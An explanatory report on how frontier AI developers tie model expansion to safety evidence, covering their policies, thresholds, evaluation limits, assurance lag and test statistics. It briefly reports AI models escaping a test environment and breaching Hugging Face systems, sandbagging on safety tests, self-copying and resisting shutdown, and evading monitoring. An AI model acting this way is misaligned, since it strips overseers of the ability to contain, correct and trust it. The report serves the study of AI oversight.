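# Capability Checkpoints for AI Systems, and Assurance That Lags Behind Capability

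## What is a capability checkpoint?

A capability checkpoint is a point at which an AI system may expand only if stated evidence of its safety exists. Expansion can mean further training, use inside the company that built the system, release to the public, or more autonomy, which is freedom to act without a person approving each step. AI developers began to publish rules of this kind in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies in this family, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of the twelve included conditions for halting a release. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

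The rules apply to frontier models, which Sexton (2026) defines in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* as the most advanced and capable AI models at a given time. Sexton also calls these models' new abilities unpredictable. Checkpoints exist largely because of this unpredictability, since a developer learns much of what a model can do only after building it.

To find out, developers run evaluations. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, defines an evaluation as a structured test of a model's capabilities in one domain, such as biology or computer security. The report adds that evaluations differ greatly in cost and in the strength of their evidence. They include both exam questions that a computer can mark in minutes and laboratory trials that take months.

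A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a policy calls for more protection. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer. His threshold, which he calls a "tripwire," is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. In the notes, he describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and he takes "substantial" to mean something like more than 10 percent.

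A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk once the capability exists. Some safeguards control what users can get out of a model, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by running a second program that detects them. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Developers need both, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

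The rule is that if capability C is present, expansion waits until there is assurance evidence A, meaning test results, audits and arguments that justify confidence that the risk is acceptable. In Karnofsky's example, A must show that a determined person would reliably fail to get weapons advice from the model, and that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer who cannot achieve this should not release the model or store it. Developers can continue as before with models that lack the capability, and this selectivity is most of the rule's appeal.

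### Two ways to pass

A model creates the risk in question only if it has the dangerous capability and the safeguards around it fail. A developer can therefore pass a checkpoint by showing either that the model lacks the capability or that the safeguards are sufficient despite it. Nobody can directly observe whether either claim is true, so the developer has to provide evidence, and the two claims require quite different tests.

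The Responsible Scaling Policy from Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, was the first policy of this kind. It set separate tests for whether a model had a dangerous capability and whether a model with that capability was safe to release. The capability test covered what the model could do at any stage of its training, or after extra work costing less than 1 percent of the training bill. Refusals did not count in the model's favor, since further training could almost certainly remove them within that budget. For the safety test, Anthropic planned to have world-class experts red-team the model, or attack it in order to test it, with its refusals and misuse detection switched on. The model would pass only if the experts failed after at least many dozens of hours per subject.

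The same behavior can therefore mean opposite things in different tests. If a model declines to answer a question about growing a pathogen during a red-teaming exercise, that is the result the developer hopes for. In a capability test, the same refusal is a problem because it may hide knowledge the model has, and the testers must find a way around it.

Both kinds of evidence also go out of date. Evidence that a capability is absent covers only the model as it was when tested, with the tools and prompts the testers gave it, and better tools may bring out more capabilities. Evidence that safeguards suffice applies to one way of deploying the model. Anthropic noted that a dangerous model might never pass red-teaming if its weights were public, since attackers could alter it freely.

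When a developer claims that a capability is absent or that safeguards hold, the evidence is that testers did not find the capability or that attackers did not find a way past the safeguards. Either claim is therefore only as good as the search. In capability tests, this search is called elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do.

### Below, above, cannot tell

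A developer who tests a model against a threshold may find that the model is below it, that the model is above it, or that the test is inconclusive. The way people build these tests makes inconclusive results common, even when the tests are run well.

In a decisive test of Karnofsky's threshold, researchers would recruit capable people with no relevant expertise, give half of them the model and the other half only search engines and textbooks, and ask everyone to make and release a biological weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it with harmless stand-ins, such as laboratory tasks on a pathogen that does not spread among humans. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes even these as expensive and slow. The most common evaluations at the time of the primer were much simpler and gave the model a task strictly easier than the dangerous one, such as answering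 questions about biology.

An easier task is more informative when a model fails it than when it passes. If a model cannot answer the questions, it very probably cannot coach a novice through building a weapon, so the result is "below". If it answers them all, it could be dangerous or harmless, because every dangerous model would pass and so would many harmless ones. Poor elicitation can also make a capable model look weak, and training on similar questions can make a model look stronger than it is.

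In a review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests weren't enough to argue that the risk was high, either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It supported an extensive laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

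A test result of "below" or "above" determines what a developer should do next. When the result is "cannot tell", the next step depends on how the rule is worded. Read literally, "if the model has capability C, add protection" requires nothing until someone establishes that the model has C. Under "expand only with evidence of safety", the same result blocks the expansion. The two rules differ in who carries the burden of proof, and a developer under commercial pressure has an obvious reason to prefer the literal reading of the first.

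Anthropic responded with precautionary treatment, applying the threshold's safeguards because its tests could not show that the model was below the threshold. Of the two ways to pass, this gives up on proving not-C and relies on S. That is sensible as long as good safeguards exist and are not too burdensome. Anthropic reports that this was true for the level it reached in 2025, but it doubts that a single company could build the safeguards needed at higher levels, and cites a RAND finding that the strongest grade of protection for model weights is not possible today. A developer whose tests return "cannot tell" at such a level must decide whether to stop or continue without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

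### Assurance lag

Assurance lag is the gap, in time or in capability, between what a system can do and what the assurance evidence covers.

A developer has a suite of fifty programming tasks, the longest of which would take a skilled person one hour. Its policy sets a threshold at forty-hour projects, and a model that can finish one alone needs much stronger monitoring before anyone may use it. The spring model solves twenty of the fifty tasks and fails nearly all the hour-long ones, which is enough to show that it is clearly below the threshold. The autumn model solves all fifty. Staff have also started giving it jobs that would take a colleague a full working day, and it finishes those too.

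The perfect score shows that the model can handle tasks of about an hour. A model that could handle eight-hour tasks would get the same score, as would one that could handle forty-hour tasks, which is over the line. Evaluators call such a test saturated because scores are too high to separate safe levels of capability from unsafe ones. The lag in capability runs from one hour to eight. If writing and checking a set of day-long tasks takes six months, the lag in time is at least six months, and it will be longer if the spring's next model can already work for two days when the new tasks are ready. Evidence about safeguards can lag in the same way. If the developer has tested a monitoring system only on hour-long records of a model's work, there is no evidence of how well it works on day-long ones.

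No one in the example has cheated or skipped a test, so the developer could truthfully publish that "the model passed through our full evaluation suite before release", but a reader would learn very little from it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), a position paper, makes a related complaint about public rules. It argues that governments presume a means of verification "that exists only partially", and that people routinely treat the substitute methods as more conclusive than they are.

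### Where the idea came from

The idea took its public form in September 2023, in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, then called ARC Evals, had been advising companies on these policies. The paper says that such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to deploy or scale further until the protections improve. A good policy would name the dangerous capabilities, the protections each one needs, the tests that give early warning, the developer's readiness to pause, and how outsiders can check that all this happens. Its two worked examples are help with biological weapons and "autonomous replication and adaptation", the capacity of an AI agent to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles.

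Anthropic's policy had taken effect a week earlier, on September 19. Anthropic credited the framework to ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano, and modeled it on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Level 2 covered the models of the day, and level 3 covered the next step up in risk. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. The British government was promoting "responsible capability scaling" at the time, and Anthropic's statement for it, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, singled out the promise to pause scaling or delay release whenever the company could scale faster than it could comply with its own safety procedures.

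Some readers saw this as a workable form of the moratorium that others were calling for. The essay *RSPs are pauses done right* called the central idea "evaluation-gated scaling" and argued that it was a concrete proposal, while pause advocates had none. Other readers worried that companies would offer voluntary policies in place of law. ARC Evals edited its statement a month after publication to say that it did not intend such policies as a substitute for regulation.

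OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed the same commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework defining when severe risks would be "intolerable" and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). The companies would set their own thresholds, with input from governments and others. At the same summit, twenty-seven nations agreed to work on shared thresholds (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*).

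Karnofsky's primer followed in September 2024 and called the general form "if-then commitments", a name Karnofsky credits to an earlier paper. The primer separated the idea from any one company's document, so that a regulator could use it too. In December, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six capabilities that might deserve such commitments.

### What the early authors expected of evaluations

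The case for the scheme depended on the tests. METR argued that people who feared AI and people who thought the fear premature could support the same policy, because development would halt where dangerous capabilities appeared and continue where they did not. METR added the condition "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" The tests had to catch danger early without constant false alarms, and ARC Evals said nobody could be sure of building such tests.

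Anthropic's first policy used effective compute to schedule its tests and set a safety margin. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation it would have taken to train an equally able model without any improvement in technique. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to have its tests trigger at about one-sixth of the level where the real danger begins. Because the margin is larger than the interval between tests, a model that narrowly passes one test should be caught by the next before it becomes dangerous. For example, if the danger begins at 60 units, the tests should trigger at 10. A model at 9 units would pass, but the next test would come by 36 units and should trigger then, well short of 60.

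The sixfold margin works only if someone knows that the warning threshold sits that far below the dangerous level, and that requires a forecast of how capability grows with computation. A year later, Anthropic could not supply one. The second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) retained the promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. In accompanying notes, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic judged the added risk to be minimal, and lengthened the interval between routine tests from three months to six so that its staff would not rush them.

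None of the early authors claimed that a test could prove a model harmless. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that no one could truly put an upper bound on what a generative model can do. The Carnegie Endowment primer says that people will probably never be able to fully rule out a dangerous capability, and that if AI advanced fast enough, if-then commitments might not mature in time to contain the risks. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, later called capability evaluations "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

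Part of that role was persuasion. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would be clear enough to show to other companies and to governments, who would then require the same safeguards of everyone. This plan depended on tests showing that the model was above the threshold. A company that could say only that it was unsure and was taking precautions had what Anthropic later called a weak case for action by others.

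## How do developers' policies tie permission to evidence?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish policies that link dangerous capabilities to protections, but the policies differ in what happens when evidence is missing. OpenAI has a flat rule that it must stop developing models in its most dangerous category until it has worked out what adequate protection would look like. Anthropic dropped a similar but more general rule in February 2026. Its current policy mostly requires it to report risks and explain its decisions, and requires delay only under certain competitive conditions.

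The companies revise these documents often. Anthropic put version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on July 8, 2026, the fifth edition in under five months. The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was at version 3.0 when METR published its December 2025 comparison, and the company revised it in April 2026. OpenAI addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and treats the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which can go further than the law requires.

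### What sets off a review

OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing report already addresses the risks. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and any agentic system (one that carries out many steps by itself) that substantially advances the frontier, even if only employees will use it. If OpenAI starts letting customers train an existing model further, or releases its weights, the earlier reports may no longer apply and the model needs a new review. If forecasts suggest that a model could cause severe harm before release, OpenAI applies the framework at a chosen point during development.

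Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models, plus any internal ones that it judges to carry significantly higher risks than those already covered. It must publish a separate analysis between reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analyzed in public, or if it finds that an internal model brings significantly higher risks from automated research or from misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In the second case, Anthropic has thirty days to publish. The model is already in use by then, so Anthropic doesn't need to complete the analysis before using it. The next Risk Report must discuss whether the decision to use the model still appears reasonable.

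### Thresholds and the evidence behind them

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is "Critical" if it creates a threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI only tracks dangers it can measure. It puts others on a second list for research, without High or Critical thresholds. That list includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, as well as sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a safety test than in real use.

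The first evidence comes from automated tests. For each one, OpenAI decides beforehand what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, give it the best tools available, and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Their findings go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outsiders.

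A model that has crossed a capability threshold needs a second report, on safeguards. OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways the harm could happen, name a safeguard against each, and decide how to measure its effectiveness and what result it must reach. The framework's examples of measures include the resources red-teamers need to break through and the time staff take to fix a newly found jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its refusals). OpenAI sets the required results separately for each deployment, so readers of the framework cannot work out in advance what result would block a given model's release.

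Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. The first is helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second is replacing the scarce experts needed to devise new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly commit sabotage, for instance by tampering with how a company trains its next model. The fourth is automating research, especially AI research.

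For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plans and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The two can differ greatly. For the threshold on help with new biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its current AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) ones. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a well-funded team could not get catastrophic help from the model or steal it. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about RAND's level 4, which is meant to stop states from stealing model weights. It does not promise to meet this standard alone.

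Anthropic's policy now uses the phrase "strong argument" in place of lists of controls. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough, and that fixed lists proved "overly rigid". It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment. A company that writes its own argument and judges its strength has a great deal of discretion.

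Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company sets each one by tracing the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities the model would need. Version 3.0 grouped the levels under misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. In METR's extracts, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind also tracked harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions.

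### Who decides, and what a failure brings

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides. Executives appoint the group's members and can act without its advice. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse decisions.

OpenAI does not deploy a High model if its safeguards are inadequate, though the group may suggest other conditions under which OpenAI could deploy it. A Critical model must also have safeguards in place during development. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would suffice for Critical models, so its policy for all three categories was to "halt further development" until it had.

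OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are demanding, but OpenAI itself decides whether most of them are met.

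Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve each Risk Report and any plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, learn of the decision afterward. They must approve it only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on what other companies' models already make possible. The report must state how much risk remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. The policy allows the two officers to go ahead even when the remaining risk is high, if they conclude that the benefits outweigh it.

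Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included conditions for halting both deployment and development, according to METR. It is less clear how much these conditions would bind the company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave Google DeepMind 12 percent for governance, a category that includes decision-making, audit and transparency, and pointed to discretionary wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

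Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of their reasoning. With each major deployment, OpenAI promises to describe its tests, explain its decision and, if the model is past the High threshold, describe the safeguards, though it may summarize or redact this information. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions, and since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees see the full text. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only if the Trust asks for a review, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that a public reader could not judge the conclusions. The reviewer may publish a dissent but cannot block a release.

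| | OpenAI (April 2025 text) | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | A deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold; sometimes a point in development | A report every 3 to 6 months; a significantly more capable release; a riskier internal model | A stated timetable for evaluations |
| Thresholds | High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Critical Capability Levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment |
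| Evidence | Automated tests, then deep dives; a separate report on safeguards | A reasoned account of capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk | Evaluations designed to bring out full capability |
| Who decides | Chief executive or designee, on the advice of an internal group; the board can reverse | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust in some cases | Some oversight provisions; 12% for governance from Stelling and colleagues |
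| If the evidence falls short | High: no deployment. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No automatic stop; a duty to delay in two competitive situations | Conditions for halting deployment and development |
| What the company publishes | Test results and reasoning for major deployments | Risk Reports, a safety roadmap, and notice of each redaction | Transparency counts toward the same 12% score |

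Meta and xAI take other approaches. Meta starts from specific catastrophes and asks whether a model would uniquely enable someone to bring one about. If it would, and Meta cannot reduce the risk, the company promises to stop development. xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores, and METR found conditions in its policy for halting deployment but none for halting development. The policy describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", wording that does not commit the company to using them. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft contained specific capability thresholds that the final version, of August 2025, left out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds.

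### Cyberattack under three policies

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, such as power grids and banks, and write working attacks that exploit them without human help.

Under OpenAI's policy, this model is Critical, and the rule at that level is to halt. The lower threshold, High, covers a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against its own misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. For cybersecurity in particular, OpenAI's reason for the second requirement is that a model able to break out of its test environment or get around monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

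Anthropic's table of thresholds does not include cyberattacks. Earlier versions of the policy listed cyber operations as a capability under "active assessment", without a formal threshold, but version 3.0 removed the reference without explanation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, suggest that the company may have come to think such attacks are unlikely to be catastrophic. Anthropic can still discuss them in a Risk Report, since the listed threats are only a minimum, and a model that might attack its own developer's systems could fall under the sabotage threshold. But a model that a customer could use to attack a power grid would not, for that reason alone, meet any threshold in the policy. This gap has become harder to overlook since Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached real systems during evaluations, as reported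 in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework covered cyber risk as a form of misuse, so a model that reached the relevant capability level would need mitigations. Meta's framework has one of the more concrete descriptions of the danger. The first cyber catastrophe it lists is an attack, automated from start to finish, on a company-sized network that is fully patched and uses multi-factor authentication.

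OpenAI has had to apply its rule to a real case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches Critical and to add safeguards for one that it expects to reach it, but has no separate rule for a model that might already have reached it. OpenAI paused some training and continued other work under stricter controls. OpenAI had also written in the framework that it expected to update it before any model became Critical, but it had not yet done so when this possibility arose.

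The new controls do settle who bears the burden of proof when monitoring flags a possible security breach. Software now inspects Astra's internal activity as Astra produces each piece of text, and passes anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI's safety, security and research teams get an alert. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An inconclusive investigation therefore leads to a pause, an outcome the rules for release never quite provide for. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

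OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework in light of this. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* called it a rewrite, prompted in part by a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test without the company's monitoring in place. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from sealed-off research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside users. The Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in these decisions, which is looser than the 2025 text, under which the group reviews every deployment within the framework's scope.

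### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, it could deploy or even store a model only in two cases. Either the model was far enough from the next capability threshold, or it had passed the threshold and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones. These cases correspond to the two ways through a checkpoint.

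Version 3.0 removed the language that implied a pause in such a case, leaving a short appendix on competitors. The appendix applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold. Anthropic would consider that threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the speed of AI progress, producing two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain (three times the computing power, each unit used three times as efficiently), a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If AI were doing much of the research but the overall pace of progress stayed the same because other sources of improvement were declining, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed.

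When Anthropic has such a model but cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, whether it must delay depends on its evidence about competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make the argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make the argument, it must delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. If a close competitor has weak protections, Anthropic has no duty to delay. It also has no duty to delay if it does not know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in, and it expects to lack such information in many cases. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in circumstances the appendix does not cover.

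Anthropic's main reason for the change is competition. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to plan for. The second reason is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause.

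An episode from the same month shows where that incentive could influence a developer. On February 10, Anthropic struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold of being able to automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, because it had promised one for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only the much higher one.

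In exchange, Anthropic took on two new reporting duties, the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap is a public list of nonbinding goals against which the company grades itself. By April, Anthropic had met two of these goals. It had launched several ambitious security research projects and produced an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards.

Williams and Freund recount that some people who had taken the old promise at face value complained that Anthropic had let it appear more binding than it was. The old policy had an escape clause. In 2023 it applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards whenever another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. The promise was therefore already conditional,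 but the default has changed. Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if it made the case for doing so. It now starts from a lower standard and raises it if rivals raise theirs, or if it is well ahead of them.

Williams and Freund think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also regret the loss of a signal to governments, which would notice if a leading company stopped work because it could not make its model safe. A report that finds the risk too high and then defends going ahead would not have the same effect. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without taking on the new reporting duties.

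They cautiously side with Anthropic. They had doubted that the company would ever pause. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred that it admit it would not pause alone. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing protection.

Some of the criticism holds even if Anthropic is right about the race. Minimum staffing for safety work, or a board vote before the release of any model above a certain level, would hardly affect the company's competitive position, and Williams and Freund ask why it did not promise such things. They also doubt that it is pushing for regulation as hard as its own argument implies it should. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has said that sufficient regulation does not look likely, which is a reason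 for Anthropic to make more of the promises it can keep on its own. It has made one move in that direction, in April 2026, when it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and required the Trust's approval of the reviewers.

### How outsiders graded the frameworks

The most detailed comparison of these documents predates the rewrite. Stelling and colleagues, at the research organization SaferAI, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. Each company received between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion. A score of 25 means the framework partly addressed the criterion with little information, and 75 means it addressed the criterion well and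 in substantial detail. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two more reviewed it.

Their ideal framework is structured as a capability checkpoint with numerical limits. A company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It then sets measurable levels of danger and the levels of protection they require, explains why these keep the risk within its limit, and pauses if the protections fall short.

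Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, Meta at 21, Google DeepMind at 20 and xAI at 16. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere had the lowest score at 8. Companies scored lowest on the risk analysis criteria, and all of them scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. Unless a company states this, outsiders cannot tell whether its thresholds are in the right place. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54 percent overall and 75 percent on governance, so the low scores do not mean that the standard is out of reach.

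The study uses "assurance processes" to mean work that gives positive evidence of safety when security and controls on use are not enough. One example is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Assurance processes matter most for loss of control, where the concern is what the model itself might do. Stelling and colleagues found the measures promised in this area "vastly underdeveloped". Companies mostly described open research questions or committed to developing unspecified protections later, so a checkpoint that depends on such a commitment has no defined requirements until the research is finished.

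Independent checking was even rarer. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, scored 75 percent, and no other company scored above 25 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The exact rankings deserve little weight. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is not meaningful because the scores depend on judgments of wording. A different assessment by AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 percent. Anthropic's grades apply to its 2025 policy, and the current one would presumably lose marks for the missing pause and gain some for the Risk Reports.

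The study also graded only what companies had written. A company could score well even if it set a threshold too high to catch anything, or score badly even if it took more care in private than it discloses. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them. Outsiders could see that lapse, but they would not see most others. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without independent audits, nobody outside a company can tell whether it is keeping its promises.

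## What evidence is enough to pass?

Neither Anthropic's "strong argument" nor OpenAI's case-by-case requirements specify how much evidence is enough. One way to judge a piece of evidence is to ask how different it would have looked if the model were dangerous. A biology quiz on which every recent model scores near 100 percent is no help, because a dangerous model would get the same score. A trial in which novices worked with the model for weeks and got no further than novices without it is better evidence, since a dangerous model would probably have helped them get further.

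### From quizzes to trials with people

Automated tests are the easiest evidence to gather, and a developer can repeat them on every new version. The Frontier Model Forum says they are commonly used to compare a new model with older ones. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than one the developer already considers safe to release, it is probably safe too. This inference fails if the developer was wrong about the older model, or if the new one is weaker in general but unusually good at the one thing an attacker needs.

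Expert red-teaming costs more because specialists have to work with the model by hand. They can follow up a partly correct answer, or notice that plausible instructions would fail in a real laboratory. Experts also help developers decide what to test. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a "bottleneck assessment", they identify a skill that would-be attackers need but lack, such as practical laboratory work, and testers check whether the model can supply it. If it can't, the developer can argue that the risk would stay low even if everyone had the model. That argument depends on the experts having picked a real bottleneck that attackers can't easily get around.

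A human uplift trial, in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with or without the model, relies less on that choice, but it needs many participants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 20 members, and that five succeed with the model and two without it, so the success rate is more than twice as high with the model. If the model made no difference and the same seven people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would still put at least five of them in the model group about one time in five. A developer could therefore truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift" from this trial even if the model doubles a novice's chances.

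Developers often start with cheap comparisons and move to expensive methods only when the cheap ones cannot clear a model. This saves money, but a model that the cheap tests wrongly clear may never reach an uplift trial. As a partial remedy, the Frontier Model Forum suggests occasionally running an uplift trial without waiting for cheaper tests to call for one, to check that the bottlenecks experts identified are real.

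Safeguard tests measure whether protections hold against a capable model or a determined user. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside its training systems, or to contact agents they should be isolated from. It has also replayed the record of the July incident with its new monitoring switched on. In the replay, the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to that incident, so the replay is limited evidence that the monitoring would catch a different one. A September incident is better evidence because nobody planned it. Containment failed when a network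 misconfiguration let a model in training reach the internet, but the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Some failures appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, while a limited group of staff was using it, in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. The original test results alone would have given a developer no sign that anything was missing. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures before restoring it.

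### What 300 clean runs rule out

Suppose that testers ask a model 300 times for something it should refuse, and it refuses every time. (All the inputs here are invented, as are those in the next example.) If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

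(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.01, or 1 percent.

A model that fails once in a hundred tries would still complete 300 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. Statisticians estimate this failure rate with the "rule of three", by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs. Here, 3 ÷ 300 is 1 percent.

If people make a million such requests, a failure rate of 1 percent means 10,000 failures. The real number may be far lower, even zero, but testers cannot tell from this test whether it is zero or 10,000. They would need about three million clean runs to lower the bound to one failure in a million uses.

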